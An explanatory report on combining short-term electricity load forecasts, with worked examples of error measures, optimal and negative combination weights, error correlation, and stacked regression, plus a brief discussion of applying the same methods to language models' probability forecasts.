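# Combining forecasts of short-term electricity demand, and whether the same methods make AI forecasts more reliable

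## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

Forecast combination merges several predictions of the same quantity, called base forecasts, into one. The simplest method is to take their plain average. More elaborate methods multiply each base forecast by a combination weight before adding them, so that a forecaster with a good record can count for more. Short-term electricity demand is convenient for studying these methods because it is a single number, its true value becomes known every day, and anyone can produce a passable forecast by repeating an old value. Researchers can apply the same arithmetic to the probabilities that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give for future events, although most of those conveniences are then missing.

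At an ox-judging competition in 1906, Francis Galton noticed that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the animal's true weight, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Forecast combinations*. The modern literature begins with *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969) by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, reprinted in Granger's collected papers (2001). They combined two sets of airline-passenger forecasts and argued that discarding the less accurate forecast usually loses useful information. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) listed more than 200 works, a handful of them on electricity demand, and called their results "virtually unanimous": combining improved accuracy, and simple averages often did about as well as complicated schemes. Wang and colleagues' review, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2023, described a shift of interest from single-number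 forecasts to probabilities. By their count, 13.8% of all forecasting papers in 2021 were about combination.

### Electricity load

Load is the electricity that consumers use in a given period. European grid operators calculate it from the supply side. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) defines total load as generation plus imports, minus exports and minus the power that goes into storage. Energy lost in the network therefore counts as load. Terna, the Italian grid operator, publishes a value for every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, for the whole country and for each of seven bidding zones, which are areas within which traders need no allocation of cross-border capacity (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, *Energy load forecasting using Terna public data*, 2025). Hourly forecasts are more common in research, and appear in 82% of the studies that *Artificial Intelligence and Statistical Techniques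 in Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2022) covers.

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the moment it refers to. The industry has no standard names for horizons. Tao Hong (2014), in *very short short medium long term load forecasting*, gives the example of an operations team for which "very short term" means 5 to 15 minutes ahead and "short term" means a few hours to a day, while an electricity retailer may call a week short term. It is more useful to distinguish horizons by the inputs they need. Past load is enough to forecast the next few minutes or hours, but for tomorrow, forecasters usually want the weather as well. The horizons relevant to this report range from minutes to a week, and the most common is a day ahead.

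Grid operators use these forecasts to schedule power stations and set reserves, because supply has to match demand continuously. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), two of whom work for French grid companies, explain in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* that suppliers care mainly about the day-ahead forecast, since it feeds directly into the spot market, while the operator also needs very short-term forecasts for balancing. A supplier whose day-ahead forecast is wrong ends up out of balance and exposed to the operator's settlement charges. European law obliges operators to publish a day-ahead load forecast at least two hours before the day-ahead market closes, and the actual load within an hour of the period's end, so these forecasts can be checked sooner than most others.

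Much of the load curve repeats. Temperature, time of day and day of the week are the biggest drivers of hourly electricity consumption in the United States, according to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). American summer days tend to have one peak and winter days two, in the morning and the evening. Demand is lower on weekends because schools and many businesses close. De Vilmarest and colleagues find a similar weekly pattern in France, where demand is lower on Sundays than on Saturdays, and lower on Monday mornings and Friday evenings than at the same times on other working days. French demand also slumps visibly in August.

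Weather and the calendar disrupt the repeating pattern of demand. Many French homes have electric heating, and the business school emlyon cites an estimate by RTE, the national grid operator, that each one-degree drop in winter temperature adds about 2,400 megawatts (MW) to demand. On a public holiday, demand on a Thursday looks like demand on a Sunday. According to APG's *Total load forecast* page, the Austrian operator's model uses only past load, the type of day with a holiday calendar and, for the day ahead, a temperature forecast. The forecasting team at NESO, Britain's system operator, also prepares for "TV pick-ups", the surges in demand when viewers of a popular programme put the kettle on at the same time.

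### Two free forecasts and a small example

Because load repeats, a past value can serve as a forecast. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) defines the two usual versions. Daily persistence repeats the last observed 24 hours, so a week-long forecast contains the same day seven times. Weekly persistence copies each hour from the same hour one week earlier. Some authors, including Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, call daily persistence a daily random walk. A weekday hybrid uses last week's value for Saturday, Sunday and Monday and the previous day's value for the other days, which avoids predicting a Monday from a Sunday.

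"Naive" benchmarks may differ between papers because the previous day's load is not always available when the forecast is made. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's load at two this afternoon does not yet have all of today's. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) has this constraint, so its naive forecast uses the load from 48 hours earlier. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo can use the previous day's load because they forecast the current day after Terna has posted the measurements for the day before.

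The table below shows invented loads for a small region, in MW, at four hours of a Monday and a Tuesday. A cold spell begins on the Tuesday. The "trained model" column stands for any forecast that uses weather and calendar data. The last forecast combines the trained model and weekly persistence by taking their simple average.

| Hour | Daily persistence | Weekly persistence | Trained model | Average of model and weekly | Actual load |
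|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 04:00 | 600 | 610 | 630 | 620 | 620 |
| Mon 08:00 | 700 | 900 | 890 | 895 | 910 |
| Mon 13:00 | 780 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 940 |
| Mon 19:00 | 880 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Tue 04:00 | 620 | 600 | 650 | 625 | 640 |
| Tue 08:00 | 910 | 890 | 920 | 905 | 950 |
| Tue 13:00 | 940 | 940 | 980 | 960 | 970 |
| Tue 19:00 | 1,020 | 990 | 1,030 | 1,010 | 1,060 |

Daily persistence fails badly on Monday because it copies Sunday's demand. On Tuesday it does better than weekly persistence because Monday was closer to the cold weather than the previous Tuesday was.

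### Measuring the error

Write $y_t$ for the actual load at hour $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast, and $n$ for the number of hours. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_t - y_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}.$$

Weekly persistence misses by 10, 10, 10 and 20 MW on Monday and by 40, 60, 30 and 70 MW on Tuesday. The eight misses total 250 MW, so the MAE is 31.25 MW. The RMSE gives large misses more weight by squaring them all before averaging. The average of the squares is 1,462.5, and its square root gives an RMSE of 38.2 MW.

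Neither figure means much unless you know how hard the series is to predict. Relative MAE accounts for this by dividing a forecast's MAE by a benchmark's MAE over the same hours. A value below 1 means the forecast beat the benchmark, and a value of 0.56 means its MAE was 44% lower, also described as a 44% gain.

| Forecast | MAE (MW) | RMSE (MW) | Relative MAE (benchmark: weekly persistence) |
|---|---|---|---|
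| Daily persistence | 82.5 | 108.5 | 2.64 |
| Weekly persistence | 31.3 | 38.2 | 1.00 |
| Weekday hybrid | 22.5 | 25.5 | 0.72 |
| Trained model | 17.5 | 19.4 | 0.56 |
| Average of model and weekly | 20.6 | 26.4 | 0.66 |

The average has a lower MAE than the weekday hybrid but a higher RMSE, because it has two large errors on Tuesday, of 45 and 50 MW. Which forecast counts as more accurate depends on how much harm a large error does, and an operator short of reserves may well prefer the hybrid.

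The choice of benchmark matters even more. The trained model's forecasts are a 44% improvement on weekly persistence, but the same forecasts are a 79% improvement on daily persistence, with a relative MAE of 0.21. Relative MAE is also unreliable when the benchmark has almost no error. ChandraMohan found a Portuguese meter whose published load equalled the value a week earlier in 99.4% of hours, so a tiny absolute error could produce a very large percentage loss or a division by zero.

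Papers also differ in how they average the ratios. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo calculate a separate relative MAE for each of the day's 96 quarter-hours over the 366 days of 2024, with Terna's own forecast as the benchmark, and take the geometric average of the results. If a forecast's error is half the benchmark's at one time of day and double it at another, the geometric average of the two ratios is 1, while an ordinary average would be 1.25.

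The combination in the example beats the trained model on Monday, but not over the two days together. Its MAE on Monday is 11.25 MW, compared with 15 MW for the model and 12.5 MW for weekly persistence. At four that morning the model is 10 MW too high and weekly persistence is 10 MW too low, so their average is exactly right. On Tuesday weekly persistence is too low at every hour, which lowers the combined forecast.

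### Judging a probability

Some forecasts are probabilities. Suppose a forecaster states each day how likely it is that the evening peak will pass 1,000 MW. One cannot subtract 70% from a yes, so the usual method codes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and that outcome. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here are five invented forecasts:

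| Day | Stated probability | Peak above 1,000 MW? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 70% | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| 3 | 60% | No (0) | 0.36 |
| 4 | 20% | No (0) | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10% | No (0) | 0.01 |

The squared gaps sum to 0.51, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.102. Most of it comes from day 3. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because the gap is always 0.5, so 0.25 is a baseline for forecasting with no information. A forecaster does worse than that on a given day only by giving the wrong outcome more than a 50% chance. For example, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 if the event does not happen.

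Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, it happens about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts at each probability level, so five are far too few. Forecasts of load can also be checked for calibration if they attach probabilities to a range of values. De Vilmarest and colleagues test whether actual French load falls below each forecast percentile as often as it should. For example, it should fall below the 1% level in one hour out of a hundred. Among the forecasts that pass, they prefer the ones with the narrowest range, which are called the sharpest.

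"More reliable" can therefore mean a smaller error or better calibration, and a forecast can be better on one measure but worse on the other. Over the five days above, the peak passed 1,000 MW twice. A forecaster who said 40% every day would match that frequency exactly and have a Brier score of 0.24, but would tell nobody which days to worry about. A forecaster who said 60% on those two days and 40% on the other three would be much more useful, and would have a lower score of 0.16. Yet this forecaster would be too cautious and poorly calibrated, since the peak passed 1,000 MW every time the forecast was 60% and never when it was 40%. A method that improves one kind of reliability may not change the other, or may make it worse, so anyone who claims that combining forecasts "helps" needs to say which kind they mean.

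### Three kinds of output to combine

A trained load model forecasts electricity demand in megawatts. Forecasters have thousands of past errors to learn from and get more every day. A weighted average of two demand forecasts is also a valid demand forecast.

A language model asked whether a central bank will cut its interest rate before June gives a probability for a single event. The outcome, yes or no, may not be known for months. There is no value from the previous day to use as a baseline, so the simple baselines are 50% or how often similar events happened in the past. Averaging several models' probabilities gives another probability, which can be scored directly with the Brier score.

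An AI evaluator is a model that grades another system's output. It judges an answer correct or incorrect, or picks the better of two answers. Several evaluators can vote, or their scores can be averaged. People can calculate an error or fit a weight only if a person supplies a reference judgement or the task comes with an answer that a program can check, because waiting does not reveal whether a verdict was right.

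## Why can a combination beat its best member?

Two forecasts can both be wrong and still have an accurate average, because an error above the true value offsets an error below it. How often this happens depends on the error correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two forecasters' errors move together. When it is close to 1, the forecasters are usually too high or too low on the same days, so averaging cancels little of the error.

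In the airline-passenger forecasts that Bates and Granger combined in 1969, the errors partly cancelled in some months and not in others. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors for 1953. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their plain average had 150, 20% lower than the better forecast. In July one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so the average was too low by 21. The forecasts missed on the same side in seven of the twelve months, and the correlation of their errors works out at about 0.55. Partial cancellation in the other five months was enough for the average to beat both forecasts, because they were almost equally good.

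### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over time. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the errors, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for their standard deviations, and $r$ for the error correlation. (The standard deviation of an unbiased forecast's error is the same thing as its RMSE.) Give the second forecast a combination weight of $w$ and the first a weight of $1-w$. The combined error is then $(1-w)e_1 + we_2$, which also averages zero, and its variance is

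$$V(w) = (1-w)^2 s_1^2 + w^2 s_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r s_1 s_2.$$

This is a U-shaped curve in $w$. To find its lowest point, set the slope to zero:

$$-2(1-w)s_1^2 + 2w s_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\,r s_1 s_2 = 0.$$

Solving for $w$, and putting the answer back into the variance, gives

$$w^* = \frac{s_1^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2}, \qquad V^* = \frac{s_1^2 s_2^2 (1-r^2)}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2}.$$

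The best combination cannot have a higher variance than the better forecast, since putting all the weight on that forecast is one option. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university lecture notes, calls this result "Diversification Pays". The result assumes that the forecaster knows $s_1$, $s_2$ and $r$ exactly.

Suppose a good forecast has $s_1 = 1$ and a much weaker one has $s_2 = 4$. The good forecast alone has a variance of 1.

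| Error correlation | Best weight on the weaker forecast | Variance with the best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 4.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.75 |
| 0.6 | -0.11 | 0.84 | 5.45 |
| 0.9 | -0.27 | 0.31 | 6.05 |

A forecast whose typical error is four times as large as another's can still improve on the better one slightly when combined with it. If their errors are uncorrelated, the weaker forecast gets a weight of 1/17, which cuts the variance by 5.9% and the RMSE by only 3%. Equal weights would be a bad mistake here, because the variance would be 4.25 times the better forecast's.

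A plain average of two forecasts beats the better one only if $s_2^2 + 2r s_1 s_2 < 3s_1^2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the RMSEs of the better and weaker forecasts and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. When the errors are uncorrelated, the average still wins if the weaker forecast's RMSE is up to 73% larger than the better one's. At a correlation of 0.8, that limit falls to 11%. The airline forecasts met this condition easily.

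A common shortcut is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error and ignore the correlation, which is hard to estimate precisely. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, list this as the Bates and Granger method in their software. In the example, it gives the weaker forecast a weight of 1/17 whatever the correlation. That weight is optimal if the errors are uncorrelated, but at a correlation of 0.6 the combination has an error variance of 1.21, so the forecaster would do better to use the stronger forecast alone.

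Bates and Granger considered only pairs. As Wang and colleagues recount, Paul Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger groups in 1974. The weights become

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is a table of the forecasters' error variances and covariances, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For two forecasts this reduces to the formula above.

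### Why a weight can be negative

The combination can be written as $f_1 + w(f_2 - f_1)$, where $f_1$ is the better forecast and $f_2$ the weaker one. The forecaster knows the gap $f_2 - f_1$ in advance, so the weaker forecast is useful whenever that gap helps to predict the better forecast's error. This is why the weaker forecast is useless at a correlation of 0.25, where the gap doesn't help, and useful again at 0.6, where it does.

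If the errors are uncorrelated and $f_2$ is above $f_1$, then $f_1$ is slightly more likely to be too low, so it makes sense to move a little towards $f_2$. At a correlation of 0.25, the gap between the forecasts gives no information about the error in $f_1$. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) describes this case, in which the weaker forecast is the better one with unrelated noise added. At 0.6, a weaker forecast that is above the better one suggests that both are too high, the weaker one by more. If the better forecast is 1,000 MW and the weaker one 1,040 MW, the best combination is about 995 MW, which is below both. In general, the weaker forecast gets a negative weight when the error correlation is larger than $s_1/s_2$.

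The invented Monday and Tuesday loads are another example. Over those eight hours, the weight on weekly persistence that minimises the mean squared error also happens to be -0.11. Both forecasts were too low for most of the second day, and weekly persistence was usually the lower of the two. The combination's mean squared error is only 3% lower than the trained model's.

Forecasters have good reason to distrust such weights. They appear when forecasts are highly correlated, and if the forecasts are also about equally accurate, the formula is very sensitive to their standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.95, two forecasts with the same standard deviation should get equal weights. If the second one's standard deviation is 10% larger, its best weight drops from 0.5 to -0.38. A forecaster with a limited record could easily misjudge the standard deviations by that much. *Downside-Controlled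 Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the formula for how much variance an uncertain weight adds.

The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), requiring weights to be non-negative has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated covariances and then solving for the weights without that constraint. Radchenko and his co-authors agree that this stabilises the weights, but see no special reason to use zero as the cut-off. When they tuned the cut-off on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, their combined forecasts of GDP growth improved on equal weights by up to 20%.

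### Why extra forecasters stop helping

Now suppose there are $n$ equally good forecasters, each with an error standard deviation of $s$, and every pair has the same error correlation $r$. None of them deserves more weight than another, so the plain average is the best combination. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, so

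$$V_n = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as the group grows but the first does not. However many forecasters join, the variance cannot fall below $rs^2$.

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two forecasts reduces the error variance from $s^2$ to $0.90s^2$. Averaging ten reduces it to $0.82s^2$, and adding more could never bring it below $0.80s^2$. Averaging just two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would do better, with a variance of $0.75s^2$.

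Another way to express this is the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters would give the same gain from averaging. Independent forecasters have a variance of $s^2$ divided by their number, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{s^2}{V_n} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.22, independent ones. As the group grows, this number approaches $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation, so the limit here is 1.25. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this kind of equivalence and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

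Part of the shared error comes from events nobody could have foreseen, which affect every forecaster equally. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, separate these shocks from each forecaster's individual noise. They examined predictions of US economic growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using every pair of forecasters with at least 40 periods in common. Even after they removed an estimate of the common shocks, the errors of every pair were positively correlated, most of them strongly. A likely reason, given by Wang and colleagues, is that forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods.

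Real forecasters are not equally good, but the formula changes little. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, shows that the variance of a plain average is always $1/n$ times the mean variance plus $(n-1)/n$ times the mean covariance. With ten forecasts, the covariances have 90% of the weight. Käso also derives a condition under which the average is sure to do at least as well as the best forecast. For ten unbiased forecasts with no negative correlations, where the best one's variance is 80% of the worst one's, the condition is met if the average correlation is 0.78 or less. Competing forecasts tend to have similar error variances, which helps explain why plain averages so often beat every member in practice. Having many forecasts matters much less, and Käso finds little benefit beyond about ten.

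### Average error and spread

The results so far are about average performance over many occasions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that holds for every single forecast, whatever the errors are like. Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be the forecasts, $\bar{f}$ their average and $y$ the true value. Then

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - \bar{f})^2.$$

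The average's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their mean squared deviation from the average. To prove this, we split each member's error $f_i - y$ into $(f_i - \bar{f}) + (\bar{f} - y)$, square it, and take the mean over all members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. The identity also holds for weighted averages if the weights sum to one.

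At 04:00 on the invented Monday, the two forecasts missed by 10 MW in opposite directions. Their mean squared error and their spread were both 100, so subtracting the spread gives a squared error of zero for the average forecast. At 19:00 on Tuesday, the forecasts were 1,030 and 990 MW and the load was 1,060 MW. Their mean squared error was 2,900 and their spread was 400, so the squared error of the average forecast was 2,500.

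Spread cannot be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. This does not guarantee that the average beats the best member. On Tuesday evening the average beat the members' mean of 2,900 but not the trained model, which had a squared error of 900. To beat the better of two forecasts, the spread has to exceed half the difference between their squared errors, which was 2,000 that evening. The guarantee is most useful to someone who has no idea which forecast is best, because picking one at random would give the members' mean squared error in the long run.

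A wider spread doesn't prove that a combined forecast is better, either. The spread was four times larger on Tuesday evening than on Monday morning, and the average was much worse. Changing the members usually changes both their mean squared error and their spread. In the earlier example with uncorrelated errors, raising the standard deviation of the weaker forecast's errors from 4 to 6 increases the expected spread from 4.25 to 9.25. But it also raises the members' mean squared error from 8.5 to 18.5, so the average's mean squared error rises from 4.25 to 9.25.

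The social scientist Scott Page calls the same identity the "Diversity Prediction Theorem" and has used it to argue that a diverse crowd makes small errors. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that more diversity does not guarantee a smaller error unless the members' ability stays the same. The objection is correct, and there is evidence that it matters in practice. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that a wider spread of forecasts went with a larger crowd error in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. One plausible explanation is that forecasters disagree most when the economy is hard to predict.

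Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their neural networks to disagree, but recognised that this could make each network less accurate. In one experiment they trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple function, withholding a different 40 from each network. The combination was about as accurate as when every network had all 200, because the extra disagreement only made up for the members' larger errors. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that, in general, diversity should be balanced against the members' own errors rather than maximised.

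The identity also applies to probabilities. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) set this out for language models' forecasts in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, and found those forecasts to be highly correlated. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared gaps are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast of 75% has a squared gap of 0.0625, and the difference of 0.0225 is the spread. Wood and colleagues prove similar formulas for several other error measures. They had to take a different approach for verdicts that are either right or wrong, and found that the effect of disagreement depends on how the correct answers are distributed.

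### Errors that every member shares

Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the members share. Suppose a large new factory opens and ten load forecasters, who all learned from older data, are each 30 MW too low on average. Each also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 MW. One forecaster has a mean squared error of $30^2 + 20^2 = 1{,}300$, and the average of all ten has $30^2 + 20^2/10 = 940$. Averaging therefore reduces the RMSE from 36 MW to 31 MW, but adding more forecasters with the same bias cannot bring it below 30 MW.

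Changing the weights does not help either, because the combined forecast is still 30 MW too low if the weights sum to one. The spread does not reveal this shared bias, since moving every forecast by the same amount leaves the spread unchanged, so forecasters who agree closely may all be wrong in the same way. Biases in opposite directions are less of a problem. The average's bias is the average of the members' biases, so a forecaster who is usually 30 MW too high would offset one who is usually 30 MW too low.

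A constant bias is easy to correct once there are enough outcomes to estimate it. Weiss and colleagues describe combining forecasts by regression with an intercept, a fixed amount added to every combined forecast. In the factory example, the intercept would approach 30 MW if the regression used data from after the opening.

Some shared errors last for only a few periods. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the combined airline forecast's errors in successive months had a correlation of about 0.54, so one forecast that was too low tended to follow another. They added half of the previous month's error to each new forecast, which reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103. This 31% reduction was larger than the 20% reduction from combining the forecasts. The correction halved the error in April, when the forecasts were too low for a second month, but increased it in May because the error had changed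 sign. The method also requires a recent error, which load forecasters have.

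## How does stacked regression choose the weights?

The formula for the best weights uses the size of each forecaster's errors and the correlations between different forecasters' errors, which have to be estimated from past forecasts and outcomes. Stacked regression uses the same record to estimate the weights directly, by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts and using the coefficients as weights. Each past forecast must come from a model that was fitted without using the outcome it predicts.

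### Regression on past forecasts

Weiss and colleagues trace the idea of combining forecasts by regression to a 1967 paper by Crane and Crotty, and credit Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan with making it popular in 1984. For $n$ base forecasts of the load $y_t$, the regression is

$$y_t = a + w_1 f_{1,t} + \dots + w_n f_{n,t} + u_t,$$

where $a$ is an intercept and $u_t$ is whatever error remains. Least squares finds the intercept and weights that make the sum of the squared $u_t$ as small as possible. Granger and Ramanathan had three versions, as *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* explains. One has no intercept and leaves the weights free, another has no intercept but makes the weights sum to one, and the last has an intercept and free weights.

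When the weights sum to one, the combined error is the weighted sum of the individual errors. Minimising its square over the record is the same calculation as the two-forecast formula, with averages of past squared errors and products of errors in place of the true variances and covariances. Granger and Ramanathan argued for unconstrained weights and an intercept, which can also correct forecasts that are too low on average or that exaggerate every rise and fall.

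Anyone combining published forecasts can run this regression as it stands, because the forecasts preceded the outcomes. Someone who also builds the base models has to be more careful, because a model can fit its own training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly.

### Why the base models must not see the outcomes

Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992) gave a general way round this. The method holds back each case in turn, trains every base model on the rest, and records each model's prediction for the missing case alongside the right answer. A second-stage model learns from these records how to turn the base models' predictions into an answer. The method then retrains the base models on all the data and passes their predictions for a new case to the second stage. The second stage can be a weighted average, but it can also be a plain average or the rule of picking the model with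 the best record, both of which Wolpert called "extraordinarily dumb".

Wolpert tested the idea on English pronunciation. Three models predicted the sound of a letter in a text, one using only that letter, another only the letter before it and the third only the letter after it. They were right on 69%, 23% and 25% of 2,189 test cases, and the combination was right on 88%. The gain was so large because each model had information that the others lacked. Load models mostly share the same weather and calendar data, so combining them is unlikely to improve accuracy as much.

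A small example shows what happens without the held-back cases. Suppose a forecaster has two models of the load at 19:00. One fits a straight line relating load to temperature. The other, a lookup model, stores the temperature and load of every past evening and returns the load of the stored evening with the nearest temperature. If the evening in question is already in the store, the lookup model returns exactly the right load. These are invented forecasts in MW:

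| Evening | Actual load | Lookup, evening in training data | Line, evening in training data | Lookup, earlier data only | Line, earlier data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,008 | 960 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,032 | 1,070 | 1,030 |
| 3 | 980 | 980 | 972 | 960 | 970 |
| 4 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,035 | 1,050 | 1,040 |

If the forecaster fits the weights to forecasts from models whose training data included these evenings, the lookup model gets a weight of 1 and the line gets 0, because the lookup model's error is zero. But on evenings it hasn't stored, the lookup model has an RMSE of 30.8 MW, against 13.2 MW for the line. If the forecaster instead uses forecasts made from earlier data only and requires the weights to sum to one, least squares gives the lookup model 0.14 and the line 0.86. The combined forecast has an RMSE of 12.4 MW, which is slightly too low as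 an estimate for new evenings because the weights were fitted to the same four evenings.

Few real models memorise their training data completely, but a flexible model usually fits that data much better than it forecasts new data. Fitting the weights in-sample therefore gives such a model too much weight.

### What Breiman tested

The statistician Leo Breiman turned Wolpert's scheme into stacked regression in 1996. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) describes the two families of base models he concentrated on. For the first, he grew a large decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and predicts each group's average. He then pruned it to get the best smaller tree of every size. For the second, he started with a linear regression on all the available variables and repeatedly removed the least useful variable. Within a family, each model is a simplified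 version of the next larger one, so their predictions are highly correlated.

Breiman held back cases, as Wolpert did, and fitted the weights to the models' predictions for those cases, which are called cross-validated predictions. Fitting the weights in-sample would have put all the weight on the most complex model. Even with held-back cases, unrestricted weights often overfitted. He first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, then settled on requiring every weight to be zero or more because that seemed to work best. He explained that non-negative weights that sum to one keep the combined prediction between the lowest and highest base predictions.

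He did not force the weights to sum to one, because the constraint made little difference and they summed to about one anyway. (*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints* lists him among those who imposed the constraint, but Chen and colleagues' account is more detailed.) The stacked model consistently had a lower mean squared error than the single model with the best cross-validation score. According to Ting and Witten (1999), the non-negative weights were crucial to this result.

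Chen and colleagues proved that a close variant of Breiman's method has a lower expected error than the single model that a standard criterion selects as best. The base models must be nested least-squares regressions, each with at least three more coefficients than the one before. The advantage is largest when the data are noisy, and part of it comes from weights that sum to slightly less than one, which pulls the predictions towards zero. The result is strong but narrow, because the proof assumes the amount of noise is known and replaces cross-validation with a penalty for complexity, and a typical set of load forecasts is not nested.

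### The steps for a load forecaster

Ordinary cross-validation does not suit load data. Holding back a Tuesday would mean training on the Wednesday after it, and neighbouring days tend to have similar weather and similar demand. The base models would look better than they could ever be in use, and the lookup model would gain the most. A load forecaster therefore keeps the data in time order:

1. Train each base model on data up to some past date.
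2. Forecast the next day with each model, using only information that was available at the time. This means the weather forecast issued then, not the weather that followed.
3. Store the forecasts in a table alongside the actual load. Move forward a day and repeat, retraining the models as often as they would be in real use.
4. When the table is long enough, fit the combination weights to it.
5. Refit the base models on all the data up to now.
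6. Forecast tomorrow with each base model and combine the forecasts using the weights.
7. Add tomorrow's row once the load is known, drop the oldest row if the table has a fixed length, and go back to step 4.

Someone who combines forecasts from outside sources needs no base models and can start with the table. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo combine the Italian operator's published forecast with daily persistence, and recalculate the weights every day from the previous four weeks of data. A longer table makes the weights steadier but slower to adapt when a model's accuracy changes.

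Dudek (2024), in *Stacking for Probabilistic Short-term Load Forecasting*, used 16 base models for each of 35 European countries. He trained them on data from 2006 to 2017 and used them to forecast 2018 day by day. For each of 100 test hours per country, he then trained a new second stage on the 2018 forecasts and loads up to the hour before. This training data all came from before the test hour, but it still gave the second stage an advantage, because a forecaster working a day ahead would not yet know the most recent loads.

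Steps 4 and 5 are also slightly mismatched, because the weights come from models trained on less data than the refitted ones. Wolpert noticed the same problem in his own scheme. The mismatch hardly matters for a model with ten years of data, but a model with only a few months may improve a lot when refitted and deserve more weight than the table suggests.

### Intercepts and restrictions

The table below shows how much the restrictions matter when Granger and Ramanathan's three regressions are fitted to the four evenings, using only the forecasts made from earlier data. The last column shows what each regression would predict at night if both base models forecast 600 MW.

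| Regression | Weight on lookup | Weight on line | Intercept (MW) | RMSE on the four evenings (MW) | Forecast when both give 600 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept, weights sum to one | 0.14 | 0.86 | none | 12.4 | 600 |
| No intercept, free weights | 0.13 | 0.86 | none | 12.2 | 599 |
| Intercept, free weights | 0.28 | 0.30 | 424 | 6.8 | 772 |

The regression with an intercept fits the evenings best by far, but it gives an absurd forecast for the night. It estimates three coefficients from only four observations, which leaves almost nothing to check the fit against.

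*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* shows that stacked regression with an intercept never fits the past worse than the version without one, which never fits worse than the version whose weights sum to one. If the base forecasts are treated as fixed, each of these restrictions lowers the variance of the next forecast or leaves it unchanged. Restrictions make the weights steadier, but they introduce a bias if the best weights don't satisfy them.

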